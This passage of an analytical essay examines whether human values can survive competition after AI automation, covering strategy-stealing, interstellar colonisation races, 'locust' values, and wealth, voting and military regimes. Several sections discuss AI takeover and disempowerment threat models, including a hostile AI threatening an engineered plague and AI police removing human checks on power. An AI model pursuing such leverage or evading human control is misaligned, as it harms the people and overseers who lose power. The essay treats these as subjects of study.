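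Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. In one, AIs with 1 per cent of all resources devote everything to the long-run future, while humans devote a tenth of their 99 per cent and spend the rest. The AIs then have 1 unit invested to the humans' 9.9, and could end up with about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that a majority might take back, for instance by taxing savers. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai doubts that it would happen only once and points out that even a single loss could take away much of the future's potential value.

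The loss can happen once or recur, depending on how people spend. If they set aside a tenth of their wealth and never touch it again, that tenth can grow as fast as the AIs' holdings. If they consume nine tenths of their returns every year, their wealth grows more slowly than the AIs' wealth, and the AIs' share keeps rising.

### Shulman's two civilisations

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, considered an extreme case of delayed spending. Two advanced civilisations, near each other in an otherwise empty universe, start colonising at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can compete despite having other uses for their resources, because they can travel at close to top speed until they reach the most distant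 galaxies within range, and only then start creating the lives they value.

Both sides would send probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an AI, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction to produce happy lives later might increase the data by one part in a billion, and the data storage would be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggests that the Eudaimonians might lose one part in a trillion of their speed. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four light days. Collisions and uneven gaps between stars would affect their progress far more.

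We can use geometry to check how much depends on this figure. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, spread in all directions through non-expanding space, and keep whatever they reach first. If one is slower by a small fraction ε, the other eventually surrounds it, leaving it with a ball of space whose radius is about 10/(2ε) light years.

| Speed lost by the slower civilisation | Radius of the region it keeps |
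|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 500 light years |
| 1 part in a million | 5 million light years |
| 1 part in a billion | 5 billion light years |
| 1 part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |

In an endless universe, any loss of speed would therefore be ruinous in the long run. Shulman relies on the reachable universe being finite. Space is expanding, and galaxies more than a few billion light years away are receding too fast for any probe to catch. A region with a radius of 5 trillion light years would extend far beyond that limit, so the two civilisations would split the reachable galaxies almost evenly. A claim of effective neutrality depends on the competition having an end date, and the expansion of space provides one. The loss of speed could be a hundred times greater than Shulman suggests and still hardly matter.

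The plan also requires the probes to keep the same goal for billions of years. Shulman answers that computers can compare duplicate copies of their instructions and correct errors, which living things do far less well. Suppose a goal takes up a billion bits, each bit has a one in a million chance of changing whenever a probe copies it, and there are 1,000 generations of probes. Without correction, there would be about a million errors. If each probe carries five copies and goes with the majority for each bit, an error survives only when at least three copies have the same bit wrong. If the copies fail independently, the chance of even one such error over all 1,000 generations is about 1 in 100,000.

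Delay does not prevent all losses. In the early stages, the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed as the Locusts do, because this would increase what they could eventually use. They would stop when few unclaimed galaxies remained. Shulman's argument is about shares, so it allows for a race that leaves both sides with less than they could have had. Even without waste, the Locusts would get half of the reachable universe.

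### Self-control and the space behind the frontier

Hanson commented that Shulman was right if the Eudaimonians held a large part of the initial frontier and had the patience to compete as aggressively as everyone else until the race was nearly over. He added that this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

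Error correction addresses only part of Hanson's worry. It can show that a probe's instructions have not changed, but not that a civilisation still wants to carry them out, or that a redesigned AI interprets them as its predecessor did. If the Eudaimonians had a one in a million chance of abandoning the plan each year, their chance of still following it would be 37 per cent after a million years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. They could fail by spending too early, or by forgetting what the expansion was for and becoming Locusts.

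Hanson's account of space colonisation in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives other values a better chance than one might expect. It describes a wave of colonists a million years from now, after technology has stopped improving, with nobody able to coordinate them. Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. At the leading edge, everyone uses close to the fastest possible strategy, because slower colonists have fallen behind. They spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to a place after they leave it.

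Far behind the edge, a few colonists who have given up the race and settled down can defend their home using few resources, because an invasion across interstellar space would use up far more than the invaders could gain. The settlers can then fill the abandoned places around them. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind, so Hanson thinks the settlers' way of life could be "somewhat arbitrary".

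In an invented example, two lineages are equally common at the frontier. One leaves settlers at one stop in 1,000, and the other at one stop in 10,000. If their settlements spread equally well, the first lineage eventually holds about ten elevenths of the territory behind the frontier. A lineage that never left settlers would hold none of it. Position at the frontier and amount of territory are therefore separate currencies, and a willingness to settle can slightly weaken the first while greatly increasing the second.

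### Locust values

In the July 2025 talk, Carlsmith gives reasons why strategy-stealing might fail even if obedient AIs did all the work. Some of these reasons matter more or less depending on which currency we count. Others apply whichever currency we count, because they concern agents that have fewer strategies available.

The main worry is an agent with locust values, one that values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. An AI that wants paperclips needs resources left over to make them, so it would join an agreement to slow down a wasteful race. An agent with locust values would refuse, because it wants to burn resources. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster.

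The geometry above implies that a lasting speed advantage of 1 per cent would confine a rival to a tiny part of one galaxy. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Shulman is therefore about how much speed can be gained by burning resources. In an online discussion, one person guessed that a tiny fraction of available resources would be enough to send enormous numbers of probes at close to top speed. Another replied that the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light. Both may be right. A probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, and is less than 1 per cent faster. But a small probe's energy is trivial compared with a star's, so both rivals might reach the point where using more energy adds almost no speed.

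The same discussion included a simple model of wasteful races. Two players each own half of one galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second galaxy. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each burns half of what they own and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, each would have finished with nearly a whole galaxy.

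If a locust agent, which cares only about capturing new territory, replaces one of them, it burns everything it has. The other player's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which captures 29 per cent of the new one. The locust agent wins the new territory by 71 to 29, but it leads by only 55 to 45 when everything that remains is counted, because the other player still owns part of the first galaxy. The size of the other player's disadvantage therefore depends on the currency, although the lead in new territory would matter more over a longer series of such contests.

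Carlsmith admits that the example is somewhat unfair, since he gets to choose the worst possible competitor. Such an agent may never arise. But agents that start without locust values can still end up with them. If people who begin to enjoy growth for its own sake gain a slight advantage over those who see it as a means, selection will favour that enjoyment in each generation.

One commenter on the talk estimated that leaving locust values completely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The estimate comes from an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, so that whoever reaches a resource first can hold it with little effort. It is an average of two outcomes, one in which almost nothing is lost and one in which almost everything is. It also counts whatever the locust agents take as worthless. Carlsmith thinks their world could be very bad,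 but leaves open whether it would contain consciousness or joy, since such agents would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit rivals.

The 80 per cent figure is a guess. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Some physicists also think that space could collapse into a lower-energy state that destroys everything it reaches. If anyone could trigger such a collapse, being good at defending territory would offer little protection.

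### Lineages that do not mind changing

Agents that do not care what their successors value can save the resources needed to check those values, which Carlsmith lists as another possible advantage. Suppose a careful lineage uses so much on checking that its resources grow by 8 per cent a year, while a careless lineage's resources grow by 10 per cent. If members with 3 per cent of the careless lineage's resources drift away from its original values each year, the resources still devoted to those values grow by only about 7 per cent a year.

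After 50 years, the careful lineage's resources have grown 55-fold and the careless lineage's 148-fold, but the resources devoted to the careless lineage's original values have grown only 33-fold. The careless lineage has more resources in total, but its original values have fewer resources behind them than the careful lineage's original values do.

This dispute is mostly about which currency to use, but changing the currency does not entirely remove the careful lineage's disadvantage. If both sides started with equal resources, the careful one now has 27 per cent of the total, and its share is still falling. Its values are losing ground to many values that nobody set out to spread. Carlsmith's point therefore holds if share of resources is what matters and checking continues to slow growth substantially. The result could reverse if checking reduced growth by less than 2 points while reckless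 experiments slowed the careless side.

A value might also spread because people are easily persuaded to adopt it. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to make the universe as complex as possible than to convince them of something subtler. Such an ideology would gain followers even without an advantage in wealth. But converts who control resources would bring those resources with them, so a lead in influence would become a lead in resources almost at once.

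Carlsmith points out that competitiveness has no single metric, which is also an objection about currency. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so one value need not be more competitive than another everywhere. But this does not undermine the idea of copying, because an agent that can copy the shark in water and the gorilla on land doesn't need to rank them overall.

### Moves that some agents will not make

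Moral constraints limit the strategies an agent can use. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or cause suffering cannot copy a winning strategy that requires any of these, and measuring success by influence instead of wealth would not give it more options. The conversion test can still lower the estimated disadvantage, since partners may offer better terms to someone who never cheats them. Carlsmith warns against relying on the recent success of free societies here, because about a hundred years of history covers very few of the possible political systems.

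Vulnerable dependants can put an AI at a disadvantage in two ways. The first is that an AI that serves humans has to spend resources keeping them alive, while one that wants paperclips does not. If the number of humans is fixed, this expense shrinks relative to a growing economy. Suppose it starts at 0.5 per cent of wealth a year and wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The total effect over all future time is 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, so the humans' side loses about 10 per cent of its relative wealth and then stops falling behind. The second disadvantage is that humans can be threatened, and this danger does not shrink as the economy grows. Christiano notes that a hostile AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans could not make an equivalent threat against something that needs no body. As a last resort, he suggests storing people safely and reviving them later, though he expects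 most people would hate to have to do this. Storage would also let someone who aims to help people alive today postpone the spending without giving up the aim.

Thinking before acting can also be a disadvantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that people who want to reflect before launching probes would lose to those who launch at once. A short delay can matter much more than a tiny loss of speed. If two civilisations 10 light years apart expand at close to the speed of light and one starts five years late, the late one reaches only about a quarter of distant space first, instead of half. If it starts ten years late, its rival has already arrived. Two groups on the same planet have almost no distance to protect them. Shulman's account contains a possible answer. A probe could carry an instruction to obey later orders instead of a finished goal, so a cautious civilisation could launch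 immediately and decide what it wanted while the probes were travelling.

Recklessness is harder to copy. In a game that one critic of strategy-stealing posted online, player A values winning at 3, player B's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. First A and then B may press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. If neither presses it, each has an even chance of winning.

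B would press, since pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and an even chance of 3 is worth only 1.5. A therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and 1.8 from pressing first. Surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so A surrenders. B wins without pressing the button, although the two began with equal chances and the same moves. A could copy everything B does except B's indifference to disaster. Changing the currency would not help, because A loses by caring about what happens to everyone. Taylor's theorem does not apply, since disaster leaves less for the players to share.

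Christiano thinks a small group might use such threats against a much larger one, for instance by threatening to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The large group could not win by copying the threat. He expects that in practice a large majority would not need to copy it, because it could stop the minority from carrying it out.

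## Which currency governs among people whose AIs obey them?

Once AI systems do nearly all the work, a person can be outperformed at every task and still get what they want. Carlsmith explains how by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every job in the long run, but people who own obedient AI systems don't need to be good at anything themselves. The systems earn money, fight if necessary and bring back resources, and the owner decides how to use those resources. Carlsmith finds this picture strange but useful, because it separates whether human labour can compete from whether human values can.

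Obedient AIs remove many of the differences between people that decide competition today. If the same model invests for a gifted trader and a hopeless one, both earn the same return. A lazy owner's agents work as hard as a diligent owner's. If everyone can afford the same advice, patience becomes the main difference between their survival indices. Owners still choose how much to save, how much risk to take and which rules to support. These choices depend heavily on what people value, so competition would select on values more directly than it does now, when talent, health and diligence also affect who succeeds.

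### Four regimes

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn a return of 10 per cent a year. The saver reinvests 90 per cent of the return and the spender reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 per cent a year. After 50 years the saver's fortune has grown 74-fold and the spender's 11-fold, which leaves the saver with 6.5 times as much. The selection coefficient between them, measured in wealth, is about 0.037 a year. Each still has one vote, so whether the saver is winning depends on the rules they live under.

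Under secure property, the governing currency is share of resources, because people can lose wealth only by spending it, giving it away or investing it badly. A fortune's growth depends on its rate of return and the fraction reinvested, until nothing unclaimed is left to invest in. People who save more than others gain share even if nobody agrees with them.

Votes are binding if the losers comply even when they are richer or better armed. A value then gains power when more voters hold it, although some voters can be far more likely than others to cast a deciding vote. The number of voters who hold it depends on births, persuasion and which newcomers the law admits. A child takes about 18 years to become a voter, and an obedient AI never becomes one. The saver can pay for AI agents to campaign, but the people they persuade can change their minds before the next election.

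Where neither property rights nor votes bind anyone, military capacity governs. It depends on industrial output and on how easily attackers can overcome defences. Wealth helps only if its owner can turn it into weapons before an attack. Suppose the spender uses 40 per cent of each year's return to buy durable weapons. After 50 years, the arsenal has cost 8.4 times the spender's original fortune. The saver is far richer but unarmed, so the spender can take everything. With enough warning, the saver could prevent this, because the saver's fortune by then earns 7.4 times its original value every year, enough to buy an equal arsenal in less than two years.

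In the last regime, people may make as many copies of themselves, or of agents that share their values, as they can afford to run. Each copy has the rights of a person, including a vote. Copies are the governing currency. If both owners spend everything they don't reinvest on running copies, the spender can run five times as many at first. The saver takes the lead only after 43 years, and the spender's copies could vote to confiscate the saver's fortune long before then.

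| Regime | Governing currency | What limits its growth | Saver compared with spender after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | Resource share | Returns, and the fraction reinvested | 6.5 to 1 |
| Binding votes | Number of voters | Births, admission and persuasion | 1 to 1 |
| Force | Military capacity | Industrial output, and the strength of defences | Depends on who armed first |
| Free replication with rights for copies | Copies | Compute | 1.3 to 1, after trailing for 43 years |

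Most societies combine several of these regimes. Markets run on property and parliaments on votes, but both rely on force, because a court's ruling or an election result means little if nobody will carry it out. If AI systems staff the police and the army, the governing currency could depend on whether they obey the law, the elected government, or whoever holds the passwords.

### What a tax does to the saver's lead

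A parliament can change how fast fortunes diverge while leaving property secure. The figures below assume that neither owner changes their saving rate and that the return before tax stays at 10 per cent.

| Tax | Saver's lead after 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 to 1 | Grows without limit |
| 2% of every fortune each year, and people spend what the state pays out | 6.5 to 1 | Grows without limit |
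| The same tax, but people save equal payouts | 3.0 to 1 | Settles at 3.9 to 1 |
| Half of all income from capital | 2.6 to 1 | Grows without limit, more slowly |
| 3.7% a year on the larger fortune only | About 1 to 1 | Stays there |

Taxing both fortunes at the same percentage slows their growth equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. A tax on capital income reduces the saver's lead, because the saver reinvests more of that income, but the saver still grows richer relative to the spender every year. Equal payouts can hold the ratio steady if people save them, because the same sum adds proportionally more to a small fortune. If the state can't rely on people to save their payouts, it has to tax large fortunes at a higher rate than small ones to stop the saver's share from growing.

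### Trammell and Patel on who inherits

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel work out what secure property would lead to under full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. If the owners of hammers make more hammers but there are no more hands to use them, each extra hammer is worth less and each pair of hands is worth more. The owners' saving therefore lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits inequality. Robots that can do every job don't need hands, so they stay useful as they multiply, and saving no longer corrects the inequality it creates.

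Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the income figure might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But they expect it to keep rising, because the rich will probably go on saving more and investing in private firms that small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

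According to Trammell and Patel, skill at investing will eventually stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget can buy the same AI advice. Most wealth will instead end up with the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue. The right amount of risk is roughly that given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The cautious gambler in the earlier example, who staked a third of their holdings each round, followed this rule exactly.

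A family that spends its capital could never earn it back by working, so Trammell and Patel expect growing use of trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. If property is secure and the trustees are obedient AIs, the values that last might be those of people who died long ago. American foundations must generally spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

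Having more children is no advantage in this account, since it divides an inheritance among more heirs. Trammell and Patel say that this would reverse if governments permanently capped income inequality. The groups with the highest birth rates could then come to dominate. Suppose the state divides 1,000,000 units a year equally among 1,000 people, so that each gets 1,000, and 10 units are enough to live on. A group that keeps having children collects a growing share of the payments, until there are 100,000 people with 10 units each. At 5 per cent growth a year, a human population would take 94 years to get there. Software that counted as a person and doubled in number every day would take a week. A rule that equalises wealth per person changes the governing currency from resources to offspring or copies, unless another rule limits births and copying.

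### Objections to the forecast

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour income would disappear completely only in the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for workers in every task or capital grows without bound. Capital can grow without bound only if each new machine earns more than savers require, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, new hardware must earn 33 per cent a year forever. Otherwise accumulation eventually stops, with capital perhaps receiving 70 or 80 per cent of all income.

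This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but it doesn't protect impatient people's share of capital. In the earlier theorem on market selection, markets favour patience even though the theorem assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. Wages do offer impatient people some protection, as long as they cannot sell their future earnings.

Albrecht's objection to taxing capital is stronger. Savers who want a fixed return after tax will save less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. While work still matters, firms then have fewer machines and pay lower wages, so the tax falls largely on workers. International agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still avoid the tax by consuming instead of saving. The table above holds saving rates fixed, so it leaves this effect out. Trammell and Patel accept that a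 capital tax would slow growth, but argue that limiting inequality is worth it.

They also stress how easily capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new returns in the other country, the amount there will double in about eight years at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or in about seven months at 100 per cent. Robot factories also don't need a trained local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

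The most basic objection is to the premise that property stays secure. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but thinks some of them are absurd. One is that people's claims to whole galaxies would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Another is that humans would still own most capital when AI systems could invest it better. Obedience answers the second point, because the AIs would invest on their owners' behalf. But it doesn't answer the first, because an AI that never steals on its own initiative might still steal on its owner's orders.

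Owners can also lose their position without theft. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud says that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Obedient AI advisers would have told them to buy factories, but aristocrats who were fond of land might have overruled them. Willingness to take good advice is therefore another trait that competition would favor when property is secure.

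### How voters could lose their hold

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier under full automation if democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep large rewards, and voters see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. It is harder to say whether democracy would last.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on people for taxes, security and running the legal system. AI could end all three kinds of dependence. Governments had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to do either.

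Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to limit how badly it treats the groups that supply its soldiers and police, because those recruits might refuse orders or let someone else take power. Machines that follow every order remove this restraint, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it begins. Law may become too complex for citizens to understand or challenge. A state that adopts these systems because its rivals do can reduce its voters' power even if no official intends to.

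They also warn that redistribution can weaken voters. A government funded by its citizens depends on their work and cooperation. If it instead distributes income from AI to people who have no other income, those people depend on the government. Payments meant to protect them from losing the competition for resources therefore give officials power over them.

Countries that depend on oil offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, compares future governments with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have paid for extensive public services. These two countries show instead that a state can be generous to people who have little say in how it runs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This fits the paper's advice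 to tax tokens early, while governments still need their citizens, though Norway also continued to tax its workers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paths to disempowerment still rely on AI systems being misaligned, that is, having goals their users don't want. Obedient AIs would help with some of these problems, for example by reading new laws for every citizen and explaining who gains from them. But obedience would not restore the state's need for taxpayers and soldiers. An AI police force that obeys the interior minister is aligned with the minister, but voters lose the protection they had when human officers might refuse orders.

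Trammell and Patel suggest that people whose work nobody needs could still have power because they can cause destruction. AI may spread this power more widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit replies that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to keep its population small and closely watched. His reply seems right to me only where machines need no human owners, since otherwise the weapons could still threaten officials and shareholders.

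### Does reproduction stay the currency under every regime?

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that the currency is descendants under every regime, and that a regime changes only which strategy works best for having them. If mobs punish people who break their norms, he thinks, people will evolve to please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, they will evolve to gain influence over it, and under an autocrat they will evolve to win the autocrat's favour.

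Under some regimes, reproduction is the governing currency. Suppose a government issues birth permits and gives each loyal citizen one and a half times as many as each citizen who isn't loyal. If children keep their parents' attitudes, loyalty spreads because it brings more permits. The odds in its favour rise by half each generation, so an even split becomes 98 to 2 after ten generations.

Now suppose the government gives every adult the same number of permits and rewards loyalty with compute instead. Loyal citizens have no more children than anyone else, so loyalty doesn't become more common, but it becomes more powerful because more and more AI agents work for loyal citizens. The saver and the spender are a simpler case. Even if neither ages or has children, the saver's share of resources rises.

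If Hanson replied that a growing fortune is a kind of reproduction, his claim would be true of any currency and would no longer predict that people will come to value descendants. He could also reply that birth limits never hold forever. If one person in a million evades them and their group grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stay constant, the group will make up half the population after about 280 years. But if property is secure, its members could be numerous and poor, and they would need votes or weapons to turn their numbers into power. Reproduction therefore governs only under some rules, so it matters whether the rules can last.

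### Must inefficient states disappear?

A country might choose rules that protect its people's values and then lose ground to countries with harsher rules. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) describes one way this could happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any job a person can. Large companies are inefficient today partly because their employees have their own aims, so they hide information and need supervision. Copies of one obedient AI would share the same aims and could get accurate information from each other. A country where a leader or small group used a single AI to run the whole economy might therefore out-compete countries that refused to do so.

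Such pressure could affect laws against monopoly. Dai argues that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies make an economy less efficient. If merged companies run by one AI could charge each other efficient prices, the economic reason for these limits would weaken. Fear of concentrated power would remain a reason, but only in countries where the people who feel it have some political influence. The efficiency gain is uncertain, since many specialised systems might work better than copies of one.

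In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked what would make less efficient countries disappear. A company that loses money goes bankrupt, but a country with slow growth usually carries on. Its voters may choose a new government, and then countries are competing to please voters. Dai agreed that without military conflict, inefficient countries need not disappear, but said they would control a smaller share of resources and have less bargaining power, so their opinions would have little influence on what eventually happens to the universe.

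Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8. After 50 years, the slower economy is 47 times as large as it was, and its people may be very content, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50 to 29 per cent. That decline matters very little if its citizens mainly want a good life at home, but it matters a great deal if they want to influence how humanity settles other galaxies.

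Shah then pointed out that competition for the universe happens only once, so natural selection cannot improve countries' strategies over many rounds. Governments would have to foresee the contest and be confident enough in that forecast to act on it. Dai conceded that the first version of the argument was too simple, and said that more ordinary pressures, such as wars, rivalry for prestige and internal politics, would come first. Dai also recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet Union seemed likely to overtake market economies. So countries can copy a rival's rules because they expect the rival to win, even if it later loses.

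Military rivalry makes Shah's objection much weaker, because a state that falls behind has reason to fear for its survival. Dai quotes a paper by Carl Shulman about emulated minds, whose economies might double every few weeks. If one economy doubled every four weeks and another every five, the first would be six times as large as the second after a year. Shulman thinks countries might abandon costly regulations rather than fall behind so quickly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could gain complete dominance through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Its rivals would then have to decide whether to use force before they became too weak.

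### Can rules hold against rivalry?

Selection can act on institutions as well as on people. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, summarises a talk arguing that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. On this argument, a technology that seems harmless can make life worse if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The reasoning is sound, but how much it shows depends on how strong the competition is and whether societies can escape it.

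Assadi names three ways to escape, and each would affect the governing currency differently. A world government could choose the currency, for instance by protecting property or by making votes binding everywhere. States could agree not to compete in a certain currency. Where defence is strong enough, a community can let its share of the total shrink without losing control of its own territory.

A world government might come about by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar jump could take a country that has 15 per cent today to 95 per cent. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can support life.

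People can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered places and drawing lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. States find this harder because they cannot easily bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and so give it 60 per cent of a disputed territory. The added territory makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding the rest later.

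AI might solve this problem if rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to verify that the machines did not secretly obey the other. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote warhead-inspection software that looked trustworthy to expert judges but could give false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

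Defence has protected unusual ways of life before. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. Many such groups lost this protection when ships improved. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether future technology will favour defence or attack.

Assadi also shows how to turn the three escapes into a minimum probability that competition will decide the future. If competition wins whenever all three fail, the probability is at least

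P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

If each of these is one half, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent if each escape has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition continue.

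Fixing the rules permanently has its own dangers. Hanson thinks that stopping evolution is not worth it, because a civilisation that kept its old values in a changing universe might slowly decay. Obedient AIs could make this worse by carrying out outdated instructions perfectly. Assadi suggests that people could reset any AI system whose goals had drifted. But a system whose goals cannot drift also cannot correct a mistake in its original goals, unless someone has the authority to change them.

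Carlsmith fears too much control as well as too little. A plan to restrain competition could prove incompetent or totalitarian in practice, even if its ideal form sounds attractive. It would also need great foresight, because selection happens at many levels, including inside the organisation meant to restrain competition. Carlsmith compares preventing dangerous rivals from growing up to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Still, Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents with locust values.

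A ban on such agents would restrict far less than a halt to all evolution. But its enforcers would still have to be stronger than anyone they might need to stop, and people with obedient AIs would have strong reason to compete for control of the enforcers. In that contest, a saver's fortune or a large family would matter only to the extent that it helped someone gain that control.
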